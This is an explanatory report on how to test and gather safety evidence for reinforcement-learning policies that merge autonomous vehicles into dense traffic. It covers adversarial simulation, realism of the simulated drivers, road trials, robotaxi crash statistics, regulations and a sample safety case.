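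*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) uses reinforcement learning to decide when to make the changes. The surrounding cars normally drive according to statistics of human driving. A separate danger measure picks out the most threatening car and its most threatening manoeuvre, and a neural network sets the probability that the car carries it out. In training, every collision incurs a penalty that grows with its weight, because heavily weighted collisions contribute most to the random error, so the network learns to make the manoeuvres that lead to them more common. Most steps of ordinary driving contain no danger and only add noise, so the program deletes them and joins up the rest. This often removes more than 99 per cent of the data.

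On 400 metres of two-lane motorway, ordinary simulation needed 190 million runs to estimate a driver's crash rate to within 30 per cent. Simulation with the trained traffic needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. The tested driver crashed in about 1 in 6 million runs in ordinary traffic and 1 in 300 in the trained traffic, but after weighting, the two estimates agreed. Tests of a real car on a track, surrounded by virtual traffic, needed 117 to 156 runs, roughly 100,000 times fewer than ordinary testing.

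Feng and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that a surrounding car completes any lane change within one second, which limits the method's use for dense merging. Their traffic cannot include a driver who stops halfway across the line or changes their mind there.

In October 2026, several of the same researchers published a two-part successor. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a fixed set of test scenarios with continuous adversarial traffic of this kind. In the second part, Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenario tests and had an estimated 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. It collided in about 7 per cent of runs when it merged into a roundabout, and in 46 per cent when another car merged in front of it. The researchers chose these cases to be hard, so the percentages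 don't apply to ordinary traffic.

The continuous traffic also exposed faults that nobody had thought to test for. When another car encroached slightly at one small roundabout, Autoware planned a way around it and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in certain positions relative to each other. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

### What to vary in a merge

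| Disturbance | What to vary | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| A driver starts to yield, then closes the gap | When the driver speeds up, and how hard | If the follower is half a metre behind at 2 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s², it hits an ego-vehicle travelling at 3 m/s after 1.4 seconds. Steering back takes about 3 seconds |
| Two cars enter the same gap | The second car's position and timing | Both drivers may be responding to the same follower's braking |
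| A hidden motorcycle | Its speed, its position between the lanes, and when it comes into view | It uses the space that the ego-vehicle enters when it edges over |
| Late detection | The delay before the policy receives new positions | In half a second, the ego-vehicle drifts 25 centimetres, and its closest distance in successful merges averaged only 30 to 40 |
| A slippery road | The grip of the tyres | With grip for 1 m/s² of braking, stopping from 3 m/s takes 4.5 metres instead of 1.1 |

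Engineers would have to extend the simulator of Saxena and colleagues before they could search for most of these. Its policy receives exact positions without delay, its vehicle model assumes tyres never slide, and it has no motorcycles. The search should also be able to combine disturbances, since a short detection delay and a slight change of mind may each be harmless alone but cause a collision together.

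Rough probabilities are enough to rank failures in stress testing, but importance sampling requires real frequencies. Measuring how often a driver yields and then closes the gap requires recordings of attempted merges, including failed ones.

### Collisions that no driver could have avoided

A search rewarded for any collision will find many that reveal no fault in the policy, such as a following driver accelerating into a stationary car. Corso and colleagues filtered these out with the RSS rules. The tested car was not at fault in most of the collisions they found before adding the rules, but it had broken the rules in every collision they found afterwards, usually for more than a quarter of the run.

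This filter would hardly work in dense traffic, where the ego-vehicle violates the RSS distance just by following the car ahead and would appear to be at fault in nearly every collision.

Liu and colleagues instead calculate how hard the tested car would have to brake. For cars cutting in, they compare this with human braking in 11,701 recorded cut-ins and leave out cases that would require harder braking than any of those drivers managed. This test is sensible when a car cuts in front of the ego-vehicle, but it does not help when the follower hits the ego-vehicle from behind, because braking would make that collision worse.

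A third option is to replay the collision with a different driver. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the attacking car's trajectory and replaces the tested system with the careful, competent driver model from a United Nations regulation. If the model avoids the collision, the tested system should have done so too. By this standard, 88.7 per cent of the collisions from the paper's generator were avoidable, compared with 7 to 45 per cent for three other generators. Most of the collisions counted with those three would therefore be of little use for judging the tested system.

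The share of collisions judged avoidable depends on the model of the reference driver. It was 79.7 and 97.1 per cent with two alternative models, and 73.8 per cent of collisions were avoidable under all three models. At roundabouts, the main model's figure fell to 57.5 per cent, partly because the reference driver can only brake along the path that the tested car took. The method uses one attacking car at a time and includes no pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists.

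The fixed path is a serious problem for merging, where the mistake may have been entering the lane at all. A reference driver who has to follow the same path into the lane may also crash, and the collision would then wrongly count as unavoidable. If the replay starts earlier and the reference driver can stay in lane, too many collisions count as avoidable, because a driver who never merges avoids nearly every merging collision. A fair reference driver would merge about as often as careful people do in the same traffic.

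Engineers should leave unavoidable collisions off the list of faults to fix but still count them in the estimated collision rate, since a policy can reduce them by merging at safer moments.

### Whether the test traffic is believable

Simulated drivers sometimes crash for reasons that have nothing to do with the tested policy. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues point out in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) that leading imitation-trained drivers collide in 5 to 6 per cent of scenes, although the human drivers they imitate hardly ever do. An engineer then has to work out which collisions are the policy's fault. Their own drivers, trained by self-play, were tested in 10,000 unfamiliar scenes, and an average of 0.44 per cent of the drivers in a scene collided. That is a large improvement, but still more than 400 times the target of one in 100,000.

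Reliable drivers are not necessarily realistic, and the reward in that study does not favour human habits of yielding. Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* that earning a high reward and driving like a person are separate qualities.

In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (April 2026), Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues used self-play to train simulated cars and articulated lorries for motorway traffic. The simulated vehicles had a 96.3 per cent success rate in 512 recorded scenes not used in training. Their average distance from the recorded positions was 2.44 metres, compared with 6.57 metres for an earlier self-play method. By two statistical measures, their trajectories were also 13 and 20 per cent closer to real traffic than those of Intelligent Driver Model drivers. These results are good for a motorway,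 but the 2.44-metre error is almost as long as the 2.7-metre gap in the merging scene.

Their training rule for collisions penalises only the car behind if the other car was clearly in front at impact. A driver who cuts in too closely can therefore escape the penalty, while the follower has a strong incentive to brake. Traffic trained this way may yield to a merging car more readily than human drivers do.

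Another way to check realism is to compare simulated crashes with real crash statistics. The ordinary traffic that Liu and colleagues simulate has 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan records, and a similar mix of crash types. However, they had no real data for checking the simulated traffic's density and speeds. A simulation can also match the overall crash rate but get behaviour in dense merges wrong, because these merges make up a tiny part of all driving. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) retrieves real crash data that suit the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers.

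Testing with recorded driving avoids the need for a driver model, but the choice of recordings can leave out dense traffic. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose 118 test cases to represent 55,920 segments of ordinary American driving and 90 crashes. They first removed every segment with an average speed below 5 miles per hour (2.2 metres per second), which would exclude some of the slow traffic in which dense merges happen.

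Generated tests are more useful when we know how unusual they are. *How corner is a corner case?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures the shortest time between one vehicle occupying a patch of road and another occupying the same patch. Because a one-second gap may be extreme in open traffic but normal in a queue, the paper ranks each result against the futures that would naturally follow from the same traffic history. The generator came within 5 percentage points of the requested rank in 1,422 of 1,440 attempts. This shows that the generator is controllable, but it doesn't establish that the ranks are right, because the same fitted model was used to set the targets and measure the results.

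None of these measures directly compares how drivers respond to someone edging into their lane. For merging, the most useful comparison would cover how many following drivers slow down, how soon, and how often they speed up again.

### Testing a policy on its own training traffic

A policy has had millions of chances to learn the habits of the drivers it trained with. If it has learned to force its way in because even uncooperative simulated drivers brake for a car in front, testing it in the same traffic is circular, because the test assumes the braking behavior it should be checking. Even 300,000 collision-free merges would show only that forcing its way in works in that traffic. The rule of three would give a precise upper limit on the collision rate in the simulator, but the rate on a street could be far higher.

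Searching for failures does not remove the circularity if the search uses the same driver model to estimate how likely disturbances are. Under that model, a following driver who deliberately closes the gap is so improbable that the search avoids this behaviour, or importance sampling gives it almost no weight.

Results from *nuPlan-R* suggest that a planner can score higher when the other cars drive the way it does. A planner that follows the Intelligent Driver Model scored 72 and 62 on two sets of scenes when the other cars followed the same model, and 71 and 57 when they were controlled by learned models. The drop is small, but this planner follows a fixed formula, whereas a trained policy can adapt to weaknesses in how the other cars drive.

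As in a fair comparison of planners, the remedy is to test with drivers that the policy has never encountered. Distelzweig and colleagues, for example, use replayed recordings, rule-based drivers, and learned drivers. Similarly, once engineers retrain the policy on failures found by a search, those failures are training data, and the next test needs new ones.

### When the search finds nothing

A search may find no collisions because the policy is safe or because the search is weak. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that search-based and learning-based methods are approximate and cannot guarantee finding the most critical scenarios. To check the search, testers can plant a known fault, for example by hiding every motorcycle from the policy, and see whether the search finds it with the same computing budget.

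If it does, a search that finds no collisions with the real policy is evidence that faults of similar size are absent, for the drivers and disturbances that the simulator can produce. To estimate the remaining risk, engineers still need importance sampling or a large number of ordinary simulated merges, and errors in the driver model affect both.

Comparing two versions of a policy is less demanding, because both face the same simulated drivers and errors in the driver model may partly cancel out. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a variant that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. An engineer can use it after each round of training to find merges that the old network completes safely and the new one does not.

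## Evidence needed for use on public roads

Simulation can show that a policy handles the sensors, cars and drivers that engineers thought to simulate. Before the policy drives among people, the engineers have to find out whether real sensors, cars and drivers are similar enough to the simulated ones. They can test this in stages, from recordings to a few cars on a few streets. The risk to other people generally grows with each stage, so the engineers should decide in advance which results would make them stop testing.

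### From recordings to public roads

| Stage | What it can reveal about merging | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded sensor data | Whether the policy still chooses sensibly with real detection errors | It steers towards occupied space, or small errors change its choice |
| Silent running beside a human driver | When the policy would have moved over and the person waited | It would have entered gaps that then closed |
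| Closed-course merges with instructed drivers | Whether the car can retreat from a driver who refuses | Any contact, or a retreat that leaves the car between lanes |
| Supervised driving on public roads | Whether ordinary drivers make room | The supervisor has to prevent a collision, or drivers yield less often than in simulation |
| Limited release without a supervisor | How often rarer problems occur, and whether local drivers adapt | Collisions or hard braking by others exceed a limit set beforehand |

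Replay is most useful with raw sensor data, because the test then includes the perception software's mistakes. *Intelligent Roundabout Insertion using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a policy tested on logs from a car with suitable sensors. The policy's input is a simplified picture of the surroundings, which both the simulator and a real car can produce.

In silent running, a person drives while the policy calculates what it would have done. Suppose the policy would have steered left beside a 2.7-metre gap, but the person waits and the follower drives on. Engineers cannot tell from the log whether the follower would have slowed for the policy. The person's own merging attempts are more informative because a rear-facing camera can record how each follower responds, including those who refuse to yield. Engineers can use these recordings to correct the simulated drivers.

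On a closed course, engineers can ask one driver to yield, another to hold speed, and a third to slow down and then close the gap once the ego-vehicle has a wheel over the lane line. The third driver tests whether the ego-vehicle can retreat, which is hard to rehearse safely anywhere else. Because these drivers follow instructions, the trials provide no evidence of how often people yield.

A supervisor on a public road offers limited protection. A car that drifts sideways at half a metre per second moves half a metre before a typical person reacts, and roughly another 30 centimetres before it starts to come back. To prevent a collision, the supervisor therefore has to decide to act while the two cars are still 80 centimetres apart.

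That is about where the simulated drivers first notice the ego-vehicle. A supervisor who intervenes this early will end many attempts before the other driver has time to respond. Supervised trials therefore need a policy that edges over more slowly and a safety layer that intervenes before the supervisor has to.

Road trials are also too small to prove that collisions are very rare. A hundred cars each making ten dense merges a day would take 300 days to complete the 300,000 collision-free merges needed to show a collision rate below one in 100,000. The trials are better suited to checking the simulator. If followers yield in 80 per cent of simulated attempts but only 60 per cent of real ones, about a hundred real attempts should be enough to detect the difference.

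### Sensor errors, delays and the car's response

A merging policy has to detect small changes in speed. If the follower brakes at 1 metre per second squared, its speed falls by 0.2 metres per second between two decisions of the policy of Saxena and colleagues. Suppose the car's estimate of that speed is typically off by 0.3 metres per second. One step of braking is then hard to distinguish from measurement error. After three steps the change is twice the typical error, but an ego-vehicle moving at 3 metres per second has travelled another 1.8 metres. A policy trained on exact speeds has never had to wait several steps to confirm that the follower is braking.

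Capasso, Bacchiani and Broggi (2020), in *From Simulation to Real World Maneuver Execution using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the benefit of adding errors in training. They trained a model-free policy to decide when to enter a roundabout, using simulated copies of real roundabouts in Parma, Italy. They shifted, resized and rotated the cars the policy perceived, and sometimes hid one. They also disturbed the ego-vehicle's path and changed the shape of the entry lanes.

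On an unfamiliar simulated roundabout, these errors cut the crash rate from 10.9 to 2.1 per cent for a policy trained on five roundabouts. For a policy trained on four, with a fifth used to select the best version, the rate fell from 4.8 to 0.9 per cent. Each figure is the average of three tests of 3,000 runs. The policies also became more cautious and took 16 to 27 per cent more steps. The extra steps did no harm in a test without a time limit, but a car this cautious could fail to merge before a dead end 20 metres away.

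Random errors may not include the combinations that do the most harm. In *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues (2019) trained policies against an adversary that disturbed the cars' observations and actions, then ran them on small model cars at a roundabout in the University of Delaware's scaled city. These policies performed considerably better than ones trained with random noise and had shorter travel times than human drivers. But the cars had learned to coordinate with one another, so the trial did not test whether people would make room for them.

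Delay is easy to overlook because in many simulators the policy receives positions and acts on them in the same instant. In a car, the sensors, perception software, network, steering and brakes all take time. With a total delay of 0.4 seconds, the policy of Saxena and colleagues would be two decisions behind. Its observation includes only the latest command, so it might steer further left because the car had not yet responded to an earlier command to steer left. Engineers can address this by adding varying delays in training and giving the network its last few commands.

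A real car may also respond more strongly or weakly than the simulated one. During training, Sisask and colleagues multiplied each vehicle's steering and acceleration by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress, even though they were only moved to another simulator, CARLA.

A new road layout can have an even larger effect. In *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control*, a policy trained on intersections left the road within the first few steps of every motorway merge. An engineer who moves a merging policy to another street should therefore repeat the early stages there, even if the traffic looks similar.

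### Trials with real vehicles

The most relevant trial with a full-sized car also took place in Parma. Capasso and colleagues installed their policy in a self-driving car, which entered a roundabout in city traffic more than 100 times without errors. Noise in sensing and localisation had made an earlier model unusable in the car.

This is good evidence that a model-free policy can move from a simulator to a street. It is weak evidence about safety, because 100 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent. The task was also easier than a dense merge, because the policy only had to find an opening, not create one. It classifies the entry as free, busy or doubtful, then accelerates, brakes or approaches carefully.

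*Learning the References of Online Model Predictive Control for Urban Self-Driving* (2023) combines a learned policy with a predictive controller. After training in simulation, the system controlled small wheeled robots without retraining. It changed lanes among stationary obstacles and overtook robots driven by people. Someone steering a small robot risks little in a collision, so such trials are a poor guide to how people behave in a traffic jam.

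None of these trials required a full-sized car to merge into a lane where every gap was too short to enter. The results suggest that steering, speed control and gap selection can transfer from simulation to physical vehicles, but negotiating with other drivers for space, which dense merging requires, remains largely untested outside simulation.

Some companies describe using reinforcement learning for vehicles on the road. Xiaomi's *DriveZero* report describes a version trained partly by self-play that its engineers put on real roads. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, a company article from March 2026, describes training for autonomous lorries in which simulated drivers learn by driving among one another. The company uses these drivers to generate millions of difficult merges, lane changes and near misses. It may, for instance, tell 60 per cent of them to change lanes at once.

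PlusAI does not name the learning algorithm, so the training may not be model-free. In the lorry, a planner generates several candidate trajectories and a safety layer screens them, unlike a design in which a network controls the vehicle by itself. The article is mainly about motorways and gives no results from the road.

PlusAI also writes that habits such as yielding to a merging vehicle emerge without a rule for politeness. The policies in the Tartu experiments yielded to one another too, but often the vehicle with priority was the one that yielded. A company that relies on self-play would have to show that its vehicles had learned to follow local custom about who yields, as well as to cooperate.

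### What robotaxi crash records can establish

The largest body of evidence about driverless cars comes from the robotaxi company Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Their rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries was 95 per cent lower.

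The comparison leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The human injury rate includes an allowance for crashes not reported to the police. Waymo counts every qualifying crash, whoever caused it, and breaks the results down by type.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
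| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Crossing or turning at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent analysis published by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police, counting doubtful cases as reportable. They found 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent).

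Sideswipes were 77 per cent less frequent, though there were only 9. Crashes in which another vehicle hit a Waymo car from behind were 40 per cent less frequent, but with 13 such crashes, the data are also consistent with no reduction. Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's own mileage figures because no national rule requires US operators to report mileage. They warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to cities that Waymo enters later.

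These are strong results for Waymo's driving as a whole, but they don't show how safely its cars merge into dense traffic, because nobody has published the number of attempts. Suppose all 12 sideways injury crashes happened during dense merges, which is the worst case. If the cars made one such merge every 100 miles, they made about 2.7 million, and the rate would be one crash in 226,000 merges. If they made one every 10,000 miles, the rate would be one in 2,300.

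A robotaxi can also avoid merging into dense traffic by driving past a blocked turn and taking another route. This is sensible for a taxi service, but it adds miles to the driving record without adding dense merges, so the record is less informative about a policy designed to push into the lane.

Injury figures also leave out most of the collisions that a dense merge is likely to cause. A collision between two cars whose speeds differ by 1 metre per second will usually scrape paint rather than injure anyone, so a policy could scrape other cars quite often and barely change the injury rate. Teoh and colleagues judged only 11 per cent of same-direction sideswipes involving driverless or supervised test cars to be possibly reportable.

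Waymo's crash record is evidence only about Waymo's cars, which have their own sensors, software and remote assistance. The published totals combine many software versions, but they include no driving by a small network trained among simulated drivers. Even Waymo does not treat the totals as proof that a new version is safe enough. It uses a separate safety case to decide that, and checks the decision afterwards against the crash record.

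### How hard a merge makes others brake

A merge can be free of collisions and still impose on the drivers behind. In the earlier example, the follower has to let a 2.7-metre gap grow to 5 metres, so it falls back by 2.3 metres relative to the traffic ahead. If it brakes steadily for the whole time available, the braking needed is

2 × 2.3 / time²

Over four seconds, the follower brakes at 0.29 metres per second squared, which a passenger would hardly notice. Halving the time to two seconds makes the braking four times as hard, at 1.15 metres per second squared, and the follower slows from 3 metres per second to 0.7. A policy that starts early and moves over gradually can therefore take the same space while making other vehicles brake much less hard.

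A second measure describes the danger at the moment the ego-vehicle enters the lane. Suppose it enters a distance d ahead of a follower who is closing at speed c and needs time r to react. To avoid a collision, the follower must brake at

c² / [2 × (d − c × r)]

If d is 2 metres and r is one second, the result is 0.5 metres per second squared when the follower is closing at 1 metre per second, and 2.25 when it is closing at 1.5. At 2 metres per second, the cars touch before the follower brakes. This measure does not depend on what the follower did, so a reckless merge does not appear gentle just because the follower was alert.

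Engineers should also record the follower's hardest braking, the speed it lost, and how many cars behind it had to slow. Some of that braking would have happened without the merge. In simulation, engineers can rerun the scene with the ego-vehicle staying in its lane and subtract the braking and slowing that still occur. On a street, they can compare the policy's merges with those of human drivers at the same place.

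Mattas, Vass and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, measured the effects of driver-assistance systems on sale in the United States. They drove six cars on a busy motorway near Nashville and recorded 692 manual and assisted lane changes. In 161 of these, another of their cars was less than 100 metres behind in the target lane. Three assistance systems provided enough data to assess safety margins, and all three made the following car slow down. One made a lane change that would be hard for the following driver to handle, according to a model of an attentive driver.

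The followers in those cases were the researchers' own safety drivers, who knew about the experiment. The filtering also removed some manual lane changes in which the driver moved over in steps while negotiating for space. Those are the human merges most like the ones a dense-traffic policy has to make, so the study is better evidence about ordinary lane changes than about merging in dense traffic.

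People may also treat a car differently once they recognise it as automated. Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, tested 36 drivers in a supervised web-based experiment. Those with an aggressive or moderate driving style felt more anxious around automated cars, and were more likely to behave aggressively towards them than towards human drivers. If the same people behave this way in traffic, drivers will refuse to make way for a recognisable robotaxi more often than for an ordinary car. But a web experiment involves no risk of a crash, so the size of the effect on a street is uncertain.

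Recordings of real driving are more reassuring about cars that follow an automated one. Lu, Tan and Zhang, in *Analysis of the impact of automated vehicle on the car-following behavior*, used Waymo's public data and found that people drove more steadily behind automated cars, mainly because those cars kept a steadier speed, but that safety did not change. A merging car is much less steady to follow, so the driver behind it may not get this benefit.

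### Relying on a driver who has priority

In dense traffic, a car that never relies on anyone to yield may never merge. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept merges that rely on others yielding, as long as the driver with priority has time to stop. Supporters of this view can also point out that queued drivers often take turns, and that a car that waits for a gap of several metres holds up everyone behind it.

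Opponents point out that the driver in the left lane has not agreed to any of this, and may be distracted or lawfully keep going. Sisask and colleagues found that their self-play policies already relied too heavily on others' cooperation. If thousands of cars run the same policy and habitually push in, one company also disadvantages everyone else in the queue.

The two views differ most when the car enters first and relies on the follower to react. They are mostly compatible with a car that requests room by indicating and edging over within its own lane, then crosses the line only after the follower has slowed. The car's safety still depends on the follower continuing to yield for another second or two, so it must be able to return to its lane for as long as possible. This standard is stricter than the one many people apply to their own driving, but the policy cannot make eye contact with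 the other driver as a person can.

### What rules and standards ask for

Most road rules do not mention merging into gaps shorter than a car. UN Regulation 171, which applies in the European Union and Japan among other places, comes close. It covers driver-assistance systems that a human must supervise. Mattas and colleagues give its formula for the critical distance to the car behind when a lane change starts:

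(v_rear − v_ego) × 1.4 + (v_rear − v_ego)² / (2 × 3) + v_ego × 1

Under the rule, the follower has 1.4 seconds to react and may then have to brake at 3 metres per second squared, and a one-second gap must remain at the end. The rule therefore already allows for braking by the other driver. If both cars travel at 3 metres per second, the reaction and braking terms are zero and the critical distance is 3 metres. The ego-vehicle is 4 metres long, so it needs a gap of more than 7 metres, before counting any room in front.

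How the car can prompt other drivers to make room depends on when the lane change counts as started. If it starts when a wheel reaches the line, the car is allowed to drift across its own lane first, which could be enough to prompt a response. If it starts with the first sideways movement, the car can only indicate until it has its 7 metres. The systems that Mattas and colleagues tested did not meet the UN requirements, but US rules did not require them to.

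US federal rules concentrate on reporting crashes. Since 2021, the road safety agency NHTSA has required companies to report crashes if automation above the most basic level was in use at the time or shortly before. At first this covered any physical contact. Since June 2025, minor incidents must be reported only if they pass a damage threshold closer to the one for police reports, as Teoh and colleagues explain. This makes comparison with human drivers easier, but light scrapes from dense merges may no longer appear in the data. Near misses and forced braking do not count as crashes.

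Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. For a dense merge, this could be tested by comparing the vehicle with such drivers on the same street, including how often they decide not to merge. Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, developers are expected to present a safety case and justify their own numerical limits. Neither the Act nor UL 4600 sets a collision rate or minimum gap for a dense merge.

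### A safety case for one left-lane merge

A safety case is easier to build for one manoeuvre in one place than for driving in general. Suppose a company wants its car to merge into the left lane of a particular street before a turn, in daylight on a dry road, at no more than 3 metres per second. Its overall claim is that fewer than one attempt in 100,000 ends in a collision, and that the merges do not force other drivers to brake hard.

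| Claim | Evidence needed | Does published work supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects every vehicle near the gap, including motorcycles, within a known error and delay | Recordings from this street, checked against independent measurements | No. The Parma trial shows only that sensing noise can make a policy unusable |
| The simulated drivers yield, refuse and change their minds as often as local drivers do | Recordings of attempted merges, including failures | In part. The 1,077 merges from a Chinese ramp are all completed ones |
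| Fewer than one simulated attempt in 100,000 ends in a collision | Tests with unfamiliar drivers, weighted by how common each behaviour is | No. The best published dense-merge results cover a few hundred runs for each type of traffic |
| The real car steers and brakes as the simulated one does | Measurements at walking pace, with varying load and tyre grip | In part, for a roundabout and for small vehicles |
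| The car can retreat or finish safely if the follower closes the gap | Closed-course trials that start the refusal at many different moments | No |
| Followers rarely have to brake harder than 2 metres per second squared | Measured braking, compared with human merges at the same place | In part, for assisted lane changes on a motorway |
| The car gives up in time if nobody yields | Supervised trials in which it drives on past the turn | No |
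| The company will notice if any of this stops being true | Counts of attempts, retreats, scrapes and hard braking after release | No. Public records give miles and crashes |

The braking limit of 2 metres per second squared is only an example, and the company would have to defend the limit it chose. The other claims need numbers too. "In time", for instance, might mean that the car is back in the middle of its lane at least 10 metres before the junction.

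The claims also depend on one another. The company can simulate millions of merges within days, but the resulting collision rate is only as reliable as its figures for how often local drivers refuse to yield. Recordings of attempted merges on that street would therefore strengthen this safety case more than another million simulated runs. The company can start collecting them with a person driving and the policy switched off.

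If the company cannot support a claim, it can restrict what the car may do. For example, it might let the car edge towards the line but cross it only when the gap already exceeds 7 metres. The car would then miss more turns, but its safety would depend much less on what the follower does next, and the company could test most of the remaining behaviour on a closed course.
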